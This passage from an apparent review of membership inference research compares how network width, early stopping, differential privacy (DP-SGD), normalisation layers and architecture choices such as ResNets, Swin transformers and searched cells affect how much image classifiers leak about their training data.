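log Λ = ½ log(σ²_out / σ²_in) + (y − μ_out)² / 2σ²_out − (y − μ_in)² / 2σ²_in

where "in" and "out" refer to models trained with and without the record. The first term is large when training on the record makes the model much more certain about it. The loss-threshold attack does not use this term, and neither does the gap. The other two terms compare how badly each kind of model misses the true value, which is closer to what the gap measures.

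Chen and colleagues report a similar measure, the number of non-members that the modified-entropy attack identifies at the same 0.1% error rate. This number was about five times as high on the larger networks as on the 4-layer CNN, while the accuracy gap was only a little over twice as large. A full-strength LiRA may therefore separate the small network from the others more sharply than the gap does. The prediction is uncertain because the line was fitted to networks with more than 90% training accuracy, and the 4-layer CNN reached 64%.

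## Larger networks can leak less when training is restrained

Most of the networks compared so far trained until they fitted nearly all their training pictures or reached their best accuracy. A developer can reduce leakage by stopping sooner or adding noise during training, at some loss of accuracy. In *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*, Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2023) found that a wide network with restrained training can leak less than a narrow one of the same accuracy. Differential privacy restrains training more strictly, and researchers using it have also moved from small networks towards large ones, although the results on medical images are mixed.

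### Wider networks at their most accurate

Tan and colleagues varied the width of three kinds of network and trained many copies at each width.

| Data | Network | Training records per copy | Copies attacked at each width | Reference models at each width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | ResNet-18 | 25,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Purchase100 shopping histories | two-layer network | 10,000 | 50 | 50 |
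| Multi30K English–German sentence pairs | transformer | 14,500 | 15 | 15 |

The ResNet-18 has four stages with w, 2w, 4w and 8w channels. The standard network has w = 64, and halving w cuts the number of parameters to about a quarter. On CIFAR-10 and Multi30K, the attacker uses reference models to set a separate loss threshold for each record, while on Purchase100 one threshold applies to all records.

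In the first experiment, each network trained until its accuracy on held-out data peaked, which is how many developers use early stopping. Wider networks were generally more accurate but also gave the attacker a larger membership advantage. Carlini and colleagues had seen the same pattern within their families of CNNs and Wide ResNets.

Tan and colleagues then attacked the networks at many points during training. At every width, the attacker's advantage grew with the number of passes through the data. It sometimes kept growing after the test error had levelled off, because the loss on training records was still falling faster than the loss on new ones. A network trained until its accuracy peaks can therefore be more exposed than one stopped a little earlier with almost the same accuracy.

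### Stopped at equal accuracy or equal leakage

To compare network widths fairly, Tan and colleagues plotted test error against membership advantage over the course of training, with one curve for each width. Once the networks had reached a sufficiently low error, the curves for wider networks lay closer to the corner where both quantities are low, which indicates a better trade-off between them.

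When Tan and colleagues stopped every network at the same test error, the wider ones leaked less. The wider networks were also more accurate when they stopped every network at the same membership advantage, although the wider ones reached that advantage after fewer training passes. The pattern held on all three data sets, and also when they used one loss threshold for all records and measured the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

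Their explanation is that a wide network learns the general pattern of the data even faster than it memorises individual records, so it reaches a given accuracy before it has fitted many of them closely. A narrow network needs more passes over the data to reach the same accuracy, and each pass further lowers the loss on its training records.

The effect probably depends on the networks being reasonably accurate. Chen and colleagues' 4-layer CNN and their ResNet-18 after 40 passes had almost the same low training and test accuracy, so the simple gap attack would do equally well on both.

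### How training on a record moves the output

Tan and colleagues reproduced both findings in logistic regression, a model simple enough to analyse exactly. It computes a weighted sum z of a record's features and converts z into a probability, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), that the label is 1 rather than 0. Training minimises the average loss plus a ridge penalty on large weights.

To describe the attack, they needed to know how the output for one record changes when that record joins the training set. They proved that, when the numbers of records and parameters are both very large, the two outputs are related by a simple rule:

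z_in = z_out + γ × (y − s(z_in))

Here y is the record's label, z_out is the output of a model trained on all the other records, and z_in is the output once the record is included. Training on a record pulls its output towards its label, and the pull is stronger the more wrong the model still is about the record. The constant γ sets the strength of the pull and depends on the data, the number of parameters and the penalty. Taking γ = 2 and a record whose label is 1 gives these values:

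| Output without the record | Probability of the correct label | Output with the record | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 4.03 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| −4 | 0.02 | −2.20 | 0.10 |

Training on a record barely changes the model's output for it if the model would have classified it correctly anyway, but changes that output a lot if the record is surprising. This is the linear counterpart of the example with the clear truck and the half-hidden truck.

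How much an attacker gains from the pull also depends on how much z_out varies between training sets. A shift of 0.67 is easy to detect if the output without the record is always within 0.1 of zero, and hard to detect if it ranges from −3 to 3.

### Perfect attacks in the limit

The same paper has a theorem that seems to contradict its main finding. If the number of parameters per training record grows without limit while the strength of the ridge penalty stays fixed, an attacker who applies the same loss threshold to every record approaches a membership advantage of 1, at which every guess is right. The theorem covers a broad class of data, including a case in which accuracy improves as parameters are added.

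The theorem is consistent with the reversal because it holds the restraint constant as the model grows. With far more parameters than records, the model can fit each record almost separately, as in linear regression. The pull γ then grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters per record, divided by the strength of the penalty. Members' losses fall towards zero, while non-members' do not. In the experiments that showed the reversal, larger models had more restraint. The wider neural networks stopped training after fewer passes, and the logistic regression models could use a different penalty at each size.

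The kind of data also matters. For the reversal in logistic regression, Tan and colleagues assumed that a few features carry all the information about the label and that the model also has a long tail of weak, irrelevant features. This tail absorbs label noise without much harm to predictions for new records. If the penalty grows in proportion to the number of parameters, γ stays finite, and the informative features keep the outputs for non-members spread out, so the attack stays imperfect. The 2022 analysis of linear regression had no such split, which is probably why a stronger ridge penalty made the attack easier there.

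### What the experiments leave open

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove that the effect is general. They tested early stopping, ridge penalties and, in a preliminary experiment, differentially private training, and expect that some other regularisers will not produce it. They do not recommend early stopping as a sufficient defence.

The experiments varied only network width, so they do not show whether a deep ResNet has the same advantage over a shallow CNN or a VGG network. The attacks used loss thresholds rather than LiRA, and the strictest setting allowed a 1% false positive rate, ten times the usual 0.1%. Rahmani and colleagues found that LiRA identified almost no members early in training, so early stopping may well protect the most exposed records too, but they did not vary network width.

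A developer who wants to stop at a chosen level of leakage also has to measure it during training, which requires reference models for each width. Training a wide network to its best accuracy produces a more accurate network that also leaks more, as in the first result.

### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

Early stopping gives no guarantee. Differential privacy (DP) does, by limiting how much any one record can change the outcome of training. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible trained models,

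P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The second number, δ, allows for rare failures, and practitioners usually set it below one divided by the number of training records.

The definition limits membership inference directly. Let S be the set of models for which an attacker would answer "member". The first probability is then the true positive rate for that record and the second is the false positive rate, so

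TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, compared this kind of limit with a real attack. At each of several privacy levels, they trained half a million small CNNs on MNIST with a blank picture added and half a million without it. All the networks started from the same weights, which makes the attack easier. The attacker used a network's loss on the blank picture to guess whether it had been trained on that picture.

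| ε | Highest possible TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest possible membership advantage | Measured advantage, 60,000 training records | Measured advantage, 100 training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 5.5% | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 8 | no limit | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

Both limits are for the larger data set. At ε = 1, the guarantee is strong even for the most exposed record. At ε = 8, a value that many image classification papers use, the guarantee alone ensures almost no protection, although the measured attack was still far from perfect.

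The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It changes ordinary training at each step:

1. Draw a random batch of about B records.
2. For each record, compute the gradient of its loss, a list of numbers that shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss.
3. If the gradient is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C. This is called clipping.
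4. Average the clipped gradients, add random noise to every entry, and update the parameters.

In symbols, with w for the parameters, η for the step size and g_i for the gradient of record i, the update is

w ← w − η × [ (1/B) Σ clip(g_i) + (σC/B) × ξ ]

where ξ is a list of independent standard normal numbers, one for each parameter, and σ sets the amount of noise.

As De and colleagues explain, the privacy guarantee depends only on the noise multiplier σ, the share of the data in each batch, and the number of steps. The size and design of the network do not matter, as long as each record's gradient depends on that record alone. Adding or removing one record changes the sum of the clipped gradients by a vector of length at most C. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so only the noise along that vector helps to hide the change, however many entries the vector has.

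Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, proved a limit that also does not depend on the network. It applies to a single pass through the data in M updates, with a worst-case attacker who sees every update. Either σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M), or the attacker can reach a membership advantage of at least ½ × (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)). For 1,000 updates, either σ is at least 0.27 or the attacker can reach an advantage of at least 0.45. In their experiments, noise at this limit already lowered accuracy considerably.

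### Noise and the number of parameters

Accuracy depends on the network because DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter. The noise vector is about σC√p/B long, where p is the number of parameters, while the averaged gradient is never longer than C.

De and colleagues' best setting for a WRN-16-4 (about 2.7 million parameters) without augmentation was σ = 3, C = 1 and batches of 4,096 pictures. This gives noise with a length of about 1.2, while the clipped gradient can be no longer than 1. With the same settings, the noise for a WRN-28-10 (36.5 million parameters) would have a length of 4.4. Because the noise grows with network size, several research groups expected large networks to do badly under DP-SGD and looked for small networks or ways to shrink the gradient.

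The length of the noise overstates the harm, however, because nearly all of the noise points in directions unrelated to the gradient. Along any single direction, the noise in the WRN-16-4 example has a typical size of 3/4,096, or about 0.0007, regardless of how many parameters the network has. Much of this noise averages out over many small steps.

### From hand-made features to Wide ResNets

In 2020 the best private image classifiers used fixed features instead of learning their own. In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, Tramèr and Boneh (2020) used DP-SGD to train simple classifiers on the output of a ScatterNet, a fixed set of wavelet filters that detects edges and textures. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, a linear classifier reached 67.0% accuracy and a small CNN on the same features reached 69.3%. The best CNN they trained directly on pixels reached 59.2%.

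Tramèr and Boneh concluded that smaller models are not easier to train privately. Their linear classifier for the MNIST digits had more parameters than the CNN it beat (40,000 against 26,000). Cutting the CIFAR-10 CNN from 551,000 parameters to 168,000, about the size of the linear CIFAR-10 model, hardly changed its accuracy.

They attributed the advantage of hand-made features to faster training. DP-SGD needs small steps so that the noise averages out, and the privacy budget limits how many steps it can take. With a small step size, noise made little difference to training for any of the models. Hand-made features let training progress quickly even in small steps. A CNN that learns from pixels could catch up by taking more steps, which a larger data set allows at the same ε, but it needed about ten times as many training images to overtake the hand-made features. A theoretical paper, *Understanding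 Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025), supports the emphasis on features. It finds that private training of a two-layer CNN needs a stronger signal relative to the noise in the data than ordinary training does.

Other researchers in this period trained shallow relatives of VGG, and the best result on CIFAR-10 without extra data, 71.7% at ε = 7.5, came from a residual network with nine layers. De and colleagues then showed that standard large networks could do much better. They started from a WRN-40-4 without normalisation layers, and at ε = 8 they made one change after another:

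| Change, added to those before it | Accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 pictures |
|---|---|
| Starting point, batches of 256 | 50.8% |
| Group normalisation | 66.3% |
| Batches of 4,096 | 70.0% |
| Weight standardisation | 71.2% |
| 16 altered copies of each picture | 78.4% |
| Averaging the parameters over training | 79.7% |

Large batches help because the noise is divided by the batch size. Weight standardisation rescales the filters of each convolution. De and colleagues averaged the gradients of 16 cropped or mirrored versions of each picture before clipping, so each picture still counted as one record and the extra versions used no additional privacy budget.

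They then tuned the networks separately for each privacy level and measured their accuracy on the official test set:

| Model | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN or linear model on hand-made features (Tramèr and Boneh) | 60.3% | 67.2% | 69.3% | not tested |
| WRN-16-4, 2.7 million parameters | 56.8% | 64.9% | 69.2% | 79.5% |
| WRN-40-4, 8.9 million parameters | 56.4% | 65.9% | 70.7% | 81.4% |

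The hand-made features still performed best at ε = 1 and ε = 2. Among the Wide ResNets, the shallower one was slightly ahead at ε = 1 and the deeper one from ε = 2 upwards. De and colleagues found that deeper networks learn more slowly at first under DP-SGD but overtake shallower ones when the privacy budget allows enough steps. Training on many altered copies of each picture helps the deeper networks learn faster, so it also changes which depth is best.

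Size helped more clearly when the networks had first been trained on ImageNet without privacy. After private fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, a WRN-28-10 reached 94.8% accuracy, while a WRN-40-4, with a quarter of the parameters, reached 93.6%. De and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger network's better pre-training, since it was also more accurate on ImageNet. The privacy guarantee covers only the CIFAR-10 images.

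In *Equivariant Differentially Private Deep Learning*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2023) argued against scaling up, because large models have difficulty learning useful information under DP-SGD, and called for sparser models instead. Their equivariant networks build symmetries such as rotation into the filters, so that one set of weights replaces several. These small networks beat the best earlier results with fewer parameters and much less computation. However, the built-in symmetry also gives the network useful structure before training, much as hand-made features do, so the results do not show that having few parameters is an advantage in itself.

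The privacy guarantee is only an upper limit on leakage, so higher accuracy at the same ε does not show that a larger network leaks less in practice. To measure the leakage, Tan and colleagues trained ResNet-18s of several widths on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD, using 19 values of ε from 1 to 100 and six step sizes, and attacked them with a single loss threshold. When they compared the best results for each width, the wider networks again had both lower test error and lower membership advantage. This is the closest match between the two lines of work, but it comes from one data set and a weak attack.

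### Replacing batch normalisation

The biggest single gain in De and colleagues' table came from dropping batch normalisation, a change that DP-SGD makes necessary. Standard ResNets use batch normalisation to rescale each channel by its mean and spread over all the pictures in the batch, so each picture affects the gradients of the others. Clipping each gradient separately then no longer limits the effect of one record, and the privacy guarantee fails.

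Removing these layers without replacing them makes deep networks hard to train, which is why the starting point in the table reached only 50.8%. Group normalisation does a similar job without mixing records. It divides the channels of each picture into groups and rescales each group by its own mean and spread. De and colleagues used 16 groups and placed the group normalisation layers inside the residual blocks, which they found crucial for deep networks.

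This replacement has become routine. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) uses a WRN-16-4 with group normalisation and weight standardisation, following De and colleagues' design. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a red-team exercise on genomic data, organised by the US standards institute NIST. The privately trained CNNs in that exercise used layer normalisation, which rescales all the channels of one record together, while the unprotected version used batch normalisation. A private network and the ordinary one it is compared with therefore often differ in design as well as training method. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) gives a second reason to avoid batch normalisation, which does not depend on DP-SGD.

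The best replacement depends on the data. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, tested several on a small CNN with ScatterNet features at ε = 3. On retinal photographs, its AUC for diagnosis was 57.1% without normalisation, 63.7% with the best version of group normalisation and 66.4% with data normalisation. Data normalisation rescales each channel by its average and spread over the whole training set. DP also requires adding noise to these statistics, which uses a little of the privacy budget. On chest X-rays, all versions were within about 2 points of each other.

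### Private training in 2025 and 2026

CIFAR-10 results have predicted results on medical data poorly. Mokhtari and colleagues trained classifiers on EyePACS, a set of 35,126 retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease, and on the CheXpert X-rays. They compared a small CNN trained on handcrafted features with a WRN-28-10, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. The figures are again AUCs for diagnosis, so higher is better.

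| Model | Retina, ε = 1 | Retina, ε = 8 | Retina, no privacy | X-ray, ε = 1 | X-ray, ε = 8 | X-ray, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN on hand-made features | 63.7% | 67.4% | 69.3% | 78.2% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| WRN-28-10 from scratch | 55.5% | 57.7% | 62.0% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 87.3% |
| WRN-28-10 pretrained on ImageNet | 69.3% | 80.8% | 83.6% | 78.5% | 82.6% | 87.6% |

Without differential privacy, the large network beat the small one on the X-rays by almost 7 points, even when trained from scratch. With differential privacy, it did slightly worse than the small one at every ε that Mokhtari and colleagues tested. On the retinal photographs, the large network did worse both with and without differential privacy unless it was first trained on ImageNet, in which case it did much better than the small one.

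The comparison is somewhat unfair to the large network trained from scratch. Mokhtari and colleagues gave every model 20 passes through the data in batches of 1,024 pictures, while De and colleagues used batches of 16,384 for their best CIFAR-10 result. Deep networks need many steps to show an advantage under DP-SGD. But De and colleagues' other techniques did not help reliably. Using altered copies of each picture, for example, generally improved results on the X-rays but worsened them on the retinal photographs.

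Private deep learning in medicine still mostly uses small networks. The 2025 review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* found that ResNet-9 and ResNet-18 were the most common choices for private image and speech classification, and that none of the studies it covered used vision transformers. The review suggests this is because large models are more sensitive to the noise added for privacy and tend to do worse under strong privacy.

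On CIFAR-10, De and colleagues' WRN-40-4 is still a standard point of comparison for networks trained from scratch. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 83.0% accuracy for its own method, against 56.4% for that network at ε = 1. The newer method protects only the images, whereas DP-SGD also protects their labels, so the two figures are not for equal protection. Mokhtari and colleagues credit the best DP-SGD results without real public data to a WRN-16-4 whose early layers had been trained on synthetic images generated by random processes.

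Recent theory explains how size and noise interact. In a layer with n inputs and n outputs, the noise is a matrix of n² random numbers. Its total length (Frobenius norm) grows in proportion to n, but its spectral norm, the most it can amplify any input, grows only with √n. If the layer becomes four times as wide, the noise becomes four times as long but its spectral norm only doubles. The gradient of a single record is a rank-one matrix, so its length and spectral norm are equal.

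Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, used this to work out how training settings should change with width. When noise dominates the updates and the developer rescales the step size to keep the updates a suitable size, the part that comes from the data still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Changing the step size cannot correct this, because it scales the data's part and the noise equally. Wang and colleagues adjust the noise and clipping in a small trial network until the ratio of noise to signal in every layer matches that of the large network. The best step size for the trial network then also suits the large one. In tests on fully connected networks, vision transformers and the language model GPT-2, step sizes found this way performed as well as or better than individually tuned ones.

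Their result is a reason for caution about comparisons under DP-SGD that tune one network and reuse its settings for a larger one, because the larger network can look worse than it would with its own tuning. The scaling laws in *VaultGemma* (2025), which describes a language model trained with DP, similarly predict the loss from the model's size, the number of training steps and the ratio of noise to batch size, so a developer chooses all three together.

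## The view that design details matter beyond size

Size, the accuracy gap and training method each explain part of the difference in leakage between networks. Some researchers think that design also has its own effect, so two networks with the same number of parameters and the same accuracy gap could still leak different amounts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this in *How Does a Deep Learning Model Architecture Impact Its Privacy?* (2022; presented at USENIX Security 2024) by comparing ResNets with transformers of similar size.

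### ResNets and transformers of similar size

Zhang and colleagues paired ResNet-50 (23.5 million parameters) with the transformer Swin-T (27.5 million), and ResNet-101 (42.5 million) with Swin-S (48.8 million), a deeper version of Swin-T. They trained all four networks with the same recipe until each classified more than 99% of its training pictures correctly. They then ran two attacks. One trains a small classifier on the outputs of a single reference model, and the other is LiRA, which gave these results:

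| Data and network | Test accuracy | Attack AUC | Balanced accuracy of the attack | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 87.2% | 0.645 | 60.1% | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Swin-T | 86.3% | 0.738 | 65.5% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 87.1% | 0.667 | 60.9% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Swin-S | 86.4% | 0.739 | 65.8% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 56.3% | 0.943 | 85.2% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-100, Swin-T | 60.0% | 0.976 | 91.1% | 28.5% |
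| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 56.5% | 0.938 | 84.8% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-100, Swin-S | 59.0% | 0.964 | 89.8% | 31.0% |

The transformer leaked more than the ResNet in every pair, and the attack's balanced accuracy was 5 to 6 points higher. Size mattered much less than design. ResNet-101 has nearly twice as many parameters as ResNet-50, but LiRA's balanced accuracy differed by less than a point between them. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the transformers leaked more than the ResNets by only about half a point on CIFAR-10, not much more than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, the gap was 5 points for the smaller pair and 10 for the larger.

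The attack with a single reference model was also mostly more accurate on transformers than on convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 69.0% on Swin-T and 63.9% on ResNet-50, but its accuracy on Swin-S and ResNet-101 differed by less than a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues also ran it on two more convolutional networks (EfficientNet-B4 and RegNetX) and two more transformers (MViTv2-T and DaViT-T) of similar size. Its accuracy was 61% to 62% on the convolutional networks and about 68% on the transformers.

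### How close the match was

In the slides for their 2024 talk, Zhang and colleagues call the comparison fair because the networks had comparable sizes, overfitting and accuracy. Each transformer has only 15% to 17% more parameters than its ResNet. The gaps between training and test accuracy are also close enough to rule them out as the cause of the difference in attack accuracy. All the networks had over 99% training accuracy, so on CIFAR-100 the gap was about 44 points for ResNet-50 and 40 for Swin-T. The gap attack would therefore be about 2 points less accurate on Swin-T, but LiRA was 6 points more accurate.

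The networks' losses differed, however. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50's losses clustered near 0 and Swin-T's near 0.5, for members and non-members alike. A cross-entropy loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.61 for the correct label, so Swin-T typically gave the correct label a much lower probability than ResNet-50 did. This may be partly due to the training recipe, which used mixup and CutMix. Mixup trains on blends of two pictures with blended labels, and CutMix pastes part of one picture into another and mixes the labels in proportion. Both soften the target probabilities, as label smoothing does, and label smoothing made Khalil and colleagues' DenseNet much easier to attack while barely changing its accuracy gap.

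Zhang and colleagues used this recipe because transformers need a more modern training procedure than older convolutional networks, and they applied it to the ResNets for fairness. This removes one difference between the networks, but the recipe may not suit both equally well. The extra leakage might therefore come from the transformers' design or from how that design responds to this recipe.

An auditor who knows a network's losses may also learn little more about its vulnerability from its design. The best predictor in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* used only the losses and predicted LiRA's success well across architectures. This result does not explain why some designs produce more revealing losses than others.

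### Turning a ResNet into a transformer-like network

Zhang and colleagues also tested ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with 27.8 million parameters, to find out which features of transformers matter. ConvNeXt-T borrows many details from transformers but does not use attention. On CIFAR-10, the attack with one reference model was right 74.7% of the time on ConvNeXt-T, 69.0% on Swin-T and 63.9% on ResNet-50. Since ConvNeXt-T was the most vulnerable of the three, attention cannot be the only cause of the difference in vulnerability.

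Zhang and colleagues then converted ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt-T through a series of small changes, which gave them 14 networks to compare. They tested these networks with gradient inversion, which reconstructs a training image from the gradients it produces, rather than membership inference. The table gives the average squared error of the reconstructions, so a lower number means more leakage.

| Change, added to those before it | Reconstruction error |
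|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.51 |
| More channels, and a different number of blocks per stage | 1.53 |
| First layer cuts the picture into separate patches | 0.90 |
| Depthwise convolutions, wider middle layers and 7×7 filters | 0.82 |
| No activation or pooling in the first layers | 0.57 |
| GELU activations instead of ReLU | 1.05 |
| One activation layer per block | 0.022 |
| One normalisation layer per block | 0.020 |
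| Layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation | 0.005 |
| Separate layers for shrinking the feature maps | 0.012 |
| Final changes, giving ConvNeXt-T | 0.018 |

They single out three changes and offer an explanation for each:

- **Fewer activation layers.** An activation layer applies a nonlinear function to every number. The usual one in ResNets, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and so discards information. A network with fewer such layers keeps more of what it learned from the training pictures.
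- **A patch-based first layer.** The first layer of a ResNet slides overlapping 7×7 filters over the picture, while ConvNeXt and transformers cut it into separate 4×4 patches. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that networks learn easily from separate patches.
- **Layer normalisation.** This layer rescales each record and then applies a learned scale and shift. Because these are fitted to the training data, they may increase overfitting.

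The evidence is strongest for the activation layers, whose removal cut the error by 98%. Layer normalisation cut it by 75%. The patch-based first layer cut it by 41%, below Zhang and colleagues' criterion of more than half, and the errors varied widely between pictures.

The explanations are less convincing than the measurements. Layer normalisation's learned scale and shift cannot explain why it would leak more than batch normalisation, which has them too. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) identifies batch normalisation itself as a source of leakage. For attention, Zhang and colleagues argue that each unit receives information from more of the image, so the network absorbs and memorises more. They assume each step of this argument without deriving it. Swin also limits attention to small windows. They acknowledge that accurate theoretical explanations are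 still difficult to establish.

Gradient inversion can reconstruct a picture more easily when the gradients preserve its details. Membership inference depends instead on the network's outputs differing between pictures it trained on and pictures it did not, and a layer that preserves detail does not necessarily increase that difference.

Zhang and colleagues used membership inference to compare networks with and without each of the three details. The attack was more successful when the details were present, while test accuracy hardly changed. This is their most direct evidence that small design choices affect membership leakage, but it does not show how much each detail contributes to the 11-point difference between ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T.

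They suggest putting activation layers back and adding more noise when training transformers with differential privacy. Swin-T was easier to attack than ResNet-50 at every noise level they tested. They also tried adding noise only to the first layers, which lowered both attack success and accuracy. Noise in only those layers does not give the whole network a differential privacy guarantee, because the other layers can still reveal a record.

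### Training from scratch and pretraining

Chen and colleagues found the reverse, with most attacks less accurate on Swin-T than on the ResNets. The most likely reason is pretraining. Only Swin-T started from ImageNet weights, because it performed poorly when trained from scratch. It reached 85% test accuracy on CIFAR-100, while Zhang and colleagues' Swin-T reached only 60%, which suggests that theirs was not pretrained.

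A fairer comparison sets Swin-T against the ResNet-50 that Chen and colleagues also started from ImageNet weights.

| | Swin-T, pretrained | ResNet-50, pretrained | ResNet-50, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 64.1% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| Modified-entropy attack | 67.9% | 58.2% | 82.3% |
| RMIA | 62.4% | 65.9% | 72.8% |
| Quantile attack | 65.2% | 72.6% | 81.1% |

Eleven of the 14 attacks were more accurate on Swin-T than on the pretrained ResNet-50, even though Swin-T had the smaller accuracy gap. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' result. But RMIA and the quantile attack were more accurate on the ResNet-50, and the best attack on it (72.6%) beat the best attack on Swin-T (67.9%). An auditor who judged each model by the strongest attack against it would rank the ResNet-50 as more exposed.

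Pretraining affected the attacks more than the design did. For each of the four attacks in the table, pretraining lowered the attack's accuracy on ResNet-50 by more than the difference in accuracy between the two pretrained networks. A developer choosing between a ResNet and a transformer for CIFAR-sized data would therefore probably gain more privacy from pretraining on public images than from the choice of design.

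Pretraining does not protect the fine-tuning records when there are few of them. In *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025), LiRA identified a median of 84% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate when models were fine-tuned on eight examples per class, 54% with 16 and 39% with 32. CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures per class, so Chen and colleagues' results are weak evidence about such small data sets.

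Pretrained networks can also leak more about some groups of training examples than others. In *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on data with misleading cues, such as bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water. On the bird data, the most vulnerable group was about ten times as vulnerable to LiRA as a group without the misleading cue, at a false positive rate of about 3%. Training methods that improved accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy did not consistently make that group less vulnerable.

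Zhang, Pang and Mauw also compared several pretrained convolutional networks and transformers on such data, and reported that the choice of architecture can affect privacy. In some cases the best reference models had a different architecture from the target, contrary to what Carlini and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. An auditor who compares architectures using only reference models that match the target's architecture may therefore underestimate how much some architectures leak.

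### Networks designed by a search program

Another way to study design is to compare many networks built from the same parts. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this in *On the Privacy Risks of Cell-Based NAS Architectures* with neural architecture search (NAS), in which a program tries designs and keeps those that perform well. Most search programs design only two small modules, called cells, and build the network by repeating them. A normal cell keeps the feature maps the same size, and a reduction cell shrinks them. In the common DARTS scheme, the program chooses eight connections for each cell and an operation for each connection, such as a convolution, pooling or a shortcut.

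Huang and colleagues compared ten networks found by architecture search with ten designed by people, including VGG, ResNet, Wide ResNet and DenseNet. They used four data sets and five kinds of attacker, from one who sees only predicted labels to one who has the network's parameters and part of its training data. When the attacker used reference models and the target's output probabilities on CIFAR-10, nine of the ten networks found by search leaked less than all ten human-designed networks.

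Much of this advantage came from the gap between training and test accuracy. Five of the searched networks had gaps below 10 points on CIFAR-10 because they had not fitted their training pictures. The network from one program, ENAS, correctly classified 66% of its training pictures and 63% of new ones. The human designs had gaps of 22 to 46 points, and some were poorly trained. For example, the ResNet reached 66% test accuracy with 15,000 training pictures, while Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 82% with the same number.

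Three searched networks allow a closer comparison with VGG because they also fitted all their training pictures. Their gaps were 22.3 to 23.6 points, slightly larger than VGG's 22.0. All but one of the searched networks leaked less than every human design, so at least two of these three leaked less than VGG despite their larger gaps.

An earlier study by Pang and colleagues found searched networks more vulnerable than human-designed ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to how that study chose its test records. The study's code selected records that the network classified with high confidence, so the members and non-members in the test did not represent the whole data set.

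### Which cell patterns leak more

Huang and colleagues attacked the 2,678 most accurate networks in a public collection of designs found by architecture search. The attacker had each network's parameters and some of its training records, and the attack AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.88. To find patterns in the designs, they compared the 297 networks with an AUC above 0.84 to the 303 with an AUC below 0.78. Average pooling was 175% more common in the reduction cells of the least exposed networks, while the most exposed networks had more convolutions in those cells.

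Leakage also depended on the position of the convolutions. In the low-leakage pattern for normal cells, most convolutions connect steps inside the cell, while in the high-leakage patterns they mainly act directly on the cell's inputs. Huang and colleagues suspect that a convolution applied directly to the input passes on precise information about the image.

They tested the patterns on ten networks by changing up to four of the eight connections in the reduction cells to the low-leakage pattern. This lowered the average attack AUC from 0.814 to 0.786 and raised test accuracy from 78.7% to 79.6%. The accuracy gap shrank by 0.9 points, which would lower the AUC of the gap attack by less than 0.005. The measured drop was about six times as large, so the edit did more than reduce the accuracy gap. The patterns also worked against the other attackers and, in most cases, on other data sets.

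The effects are small, however, and a cell's design predicts leakage poorly. Huang and colleagues trained six kinds of model to predict the attack AUC from the cell design. The best explained 13% of the variation between networks, and the one they used to extract the patterns explained 8%. The remaining variation may come from the randomness of training or from combinations of features that these models missed. Huang and colleagues also found that deeper networks tended to leak less and wider ones more, so two networks with the same number of parameters may differ in leakage because of their shape.

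### The length of a network's internal representations

Fang and Kim (2024), in *Representation Magnitude Has a Liability to Privacy Vulnerability*, looked at the last stage of the network, which almost all classifiers share. Before giving its answer, a network turns each picture into a list of numbers, the feature vector g. The final layer has one weight vector w_i for each label i, and computes a score:

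z_i = ‖g‖ × ‖w_i‖ × cos θ_i + b_i

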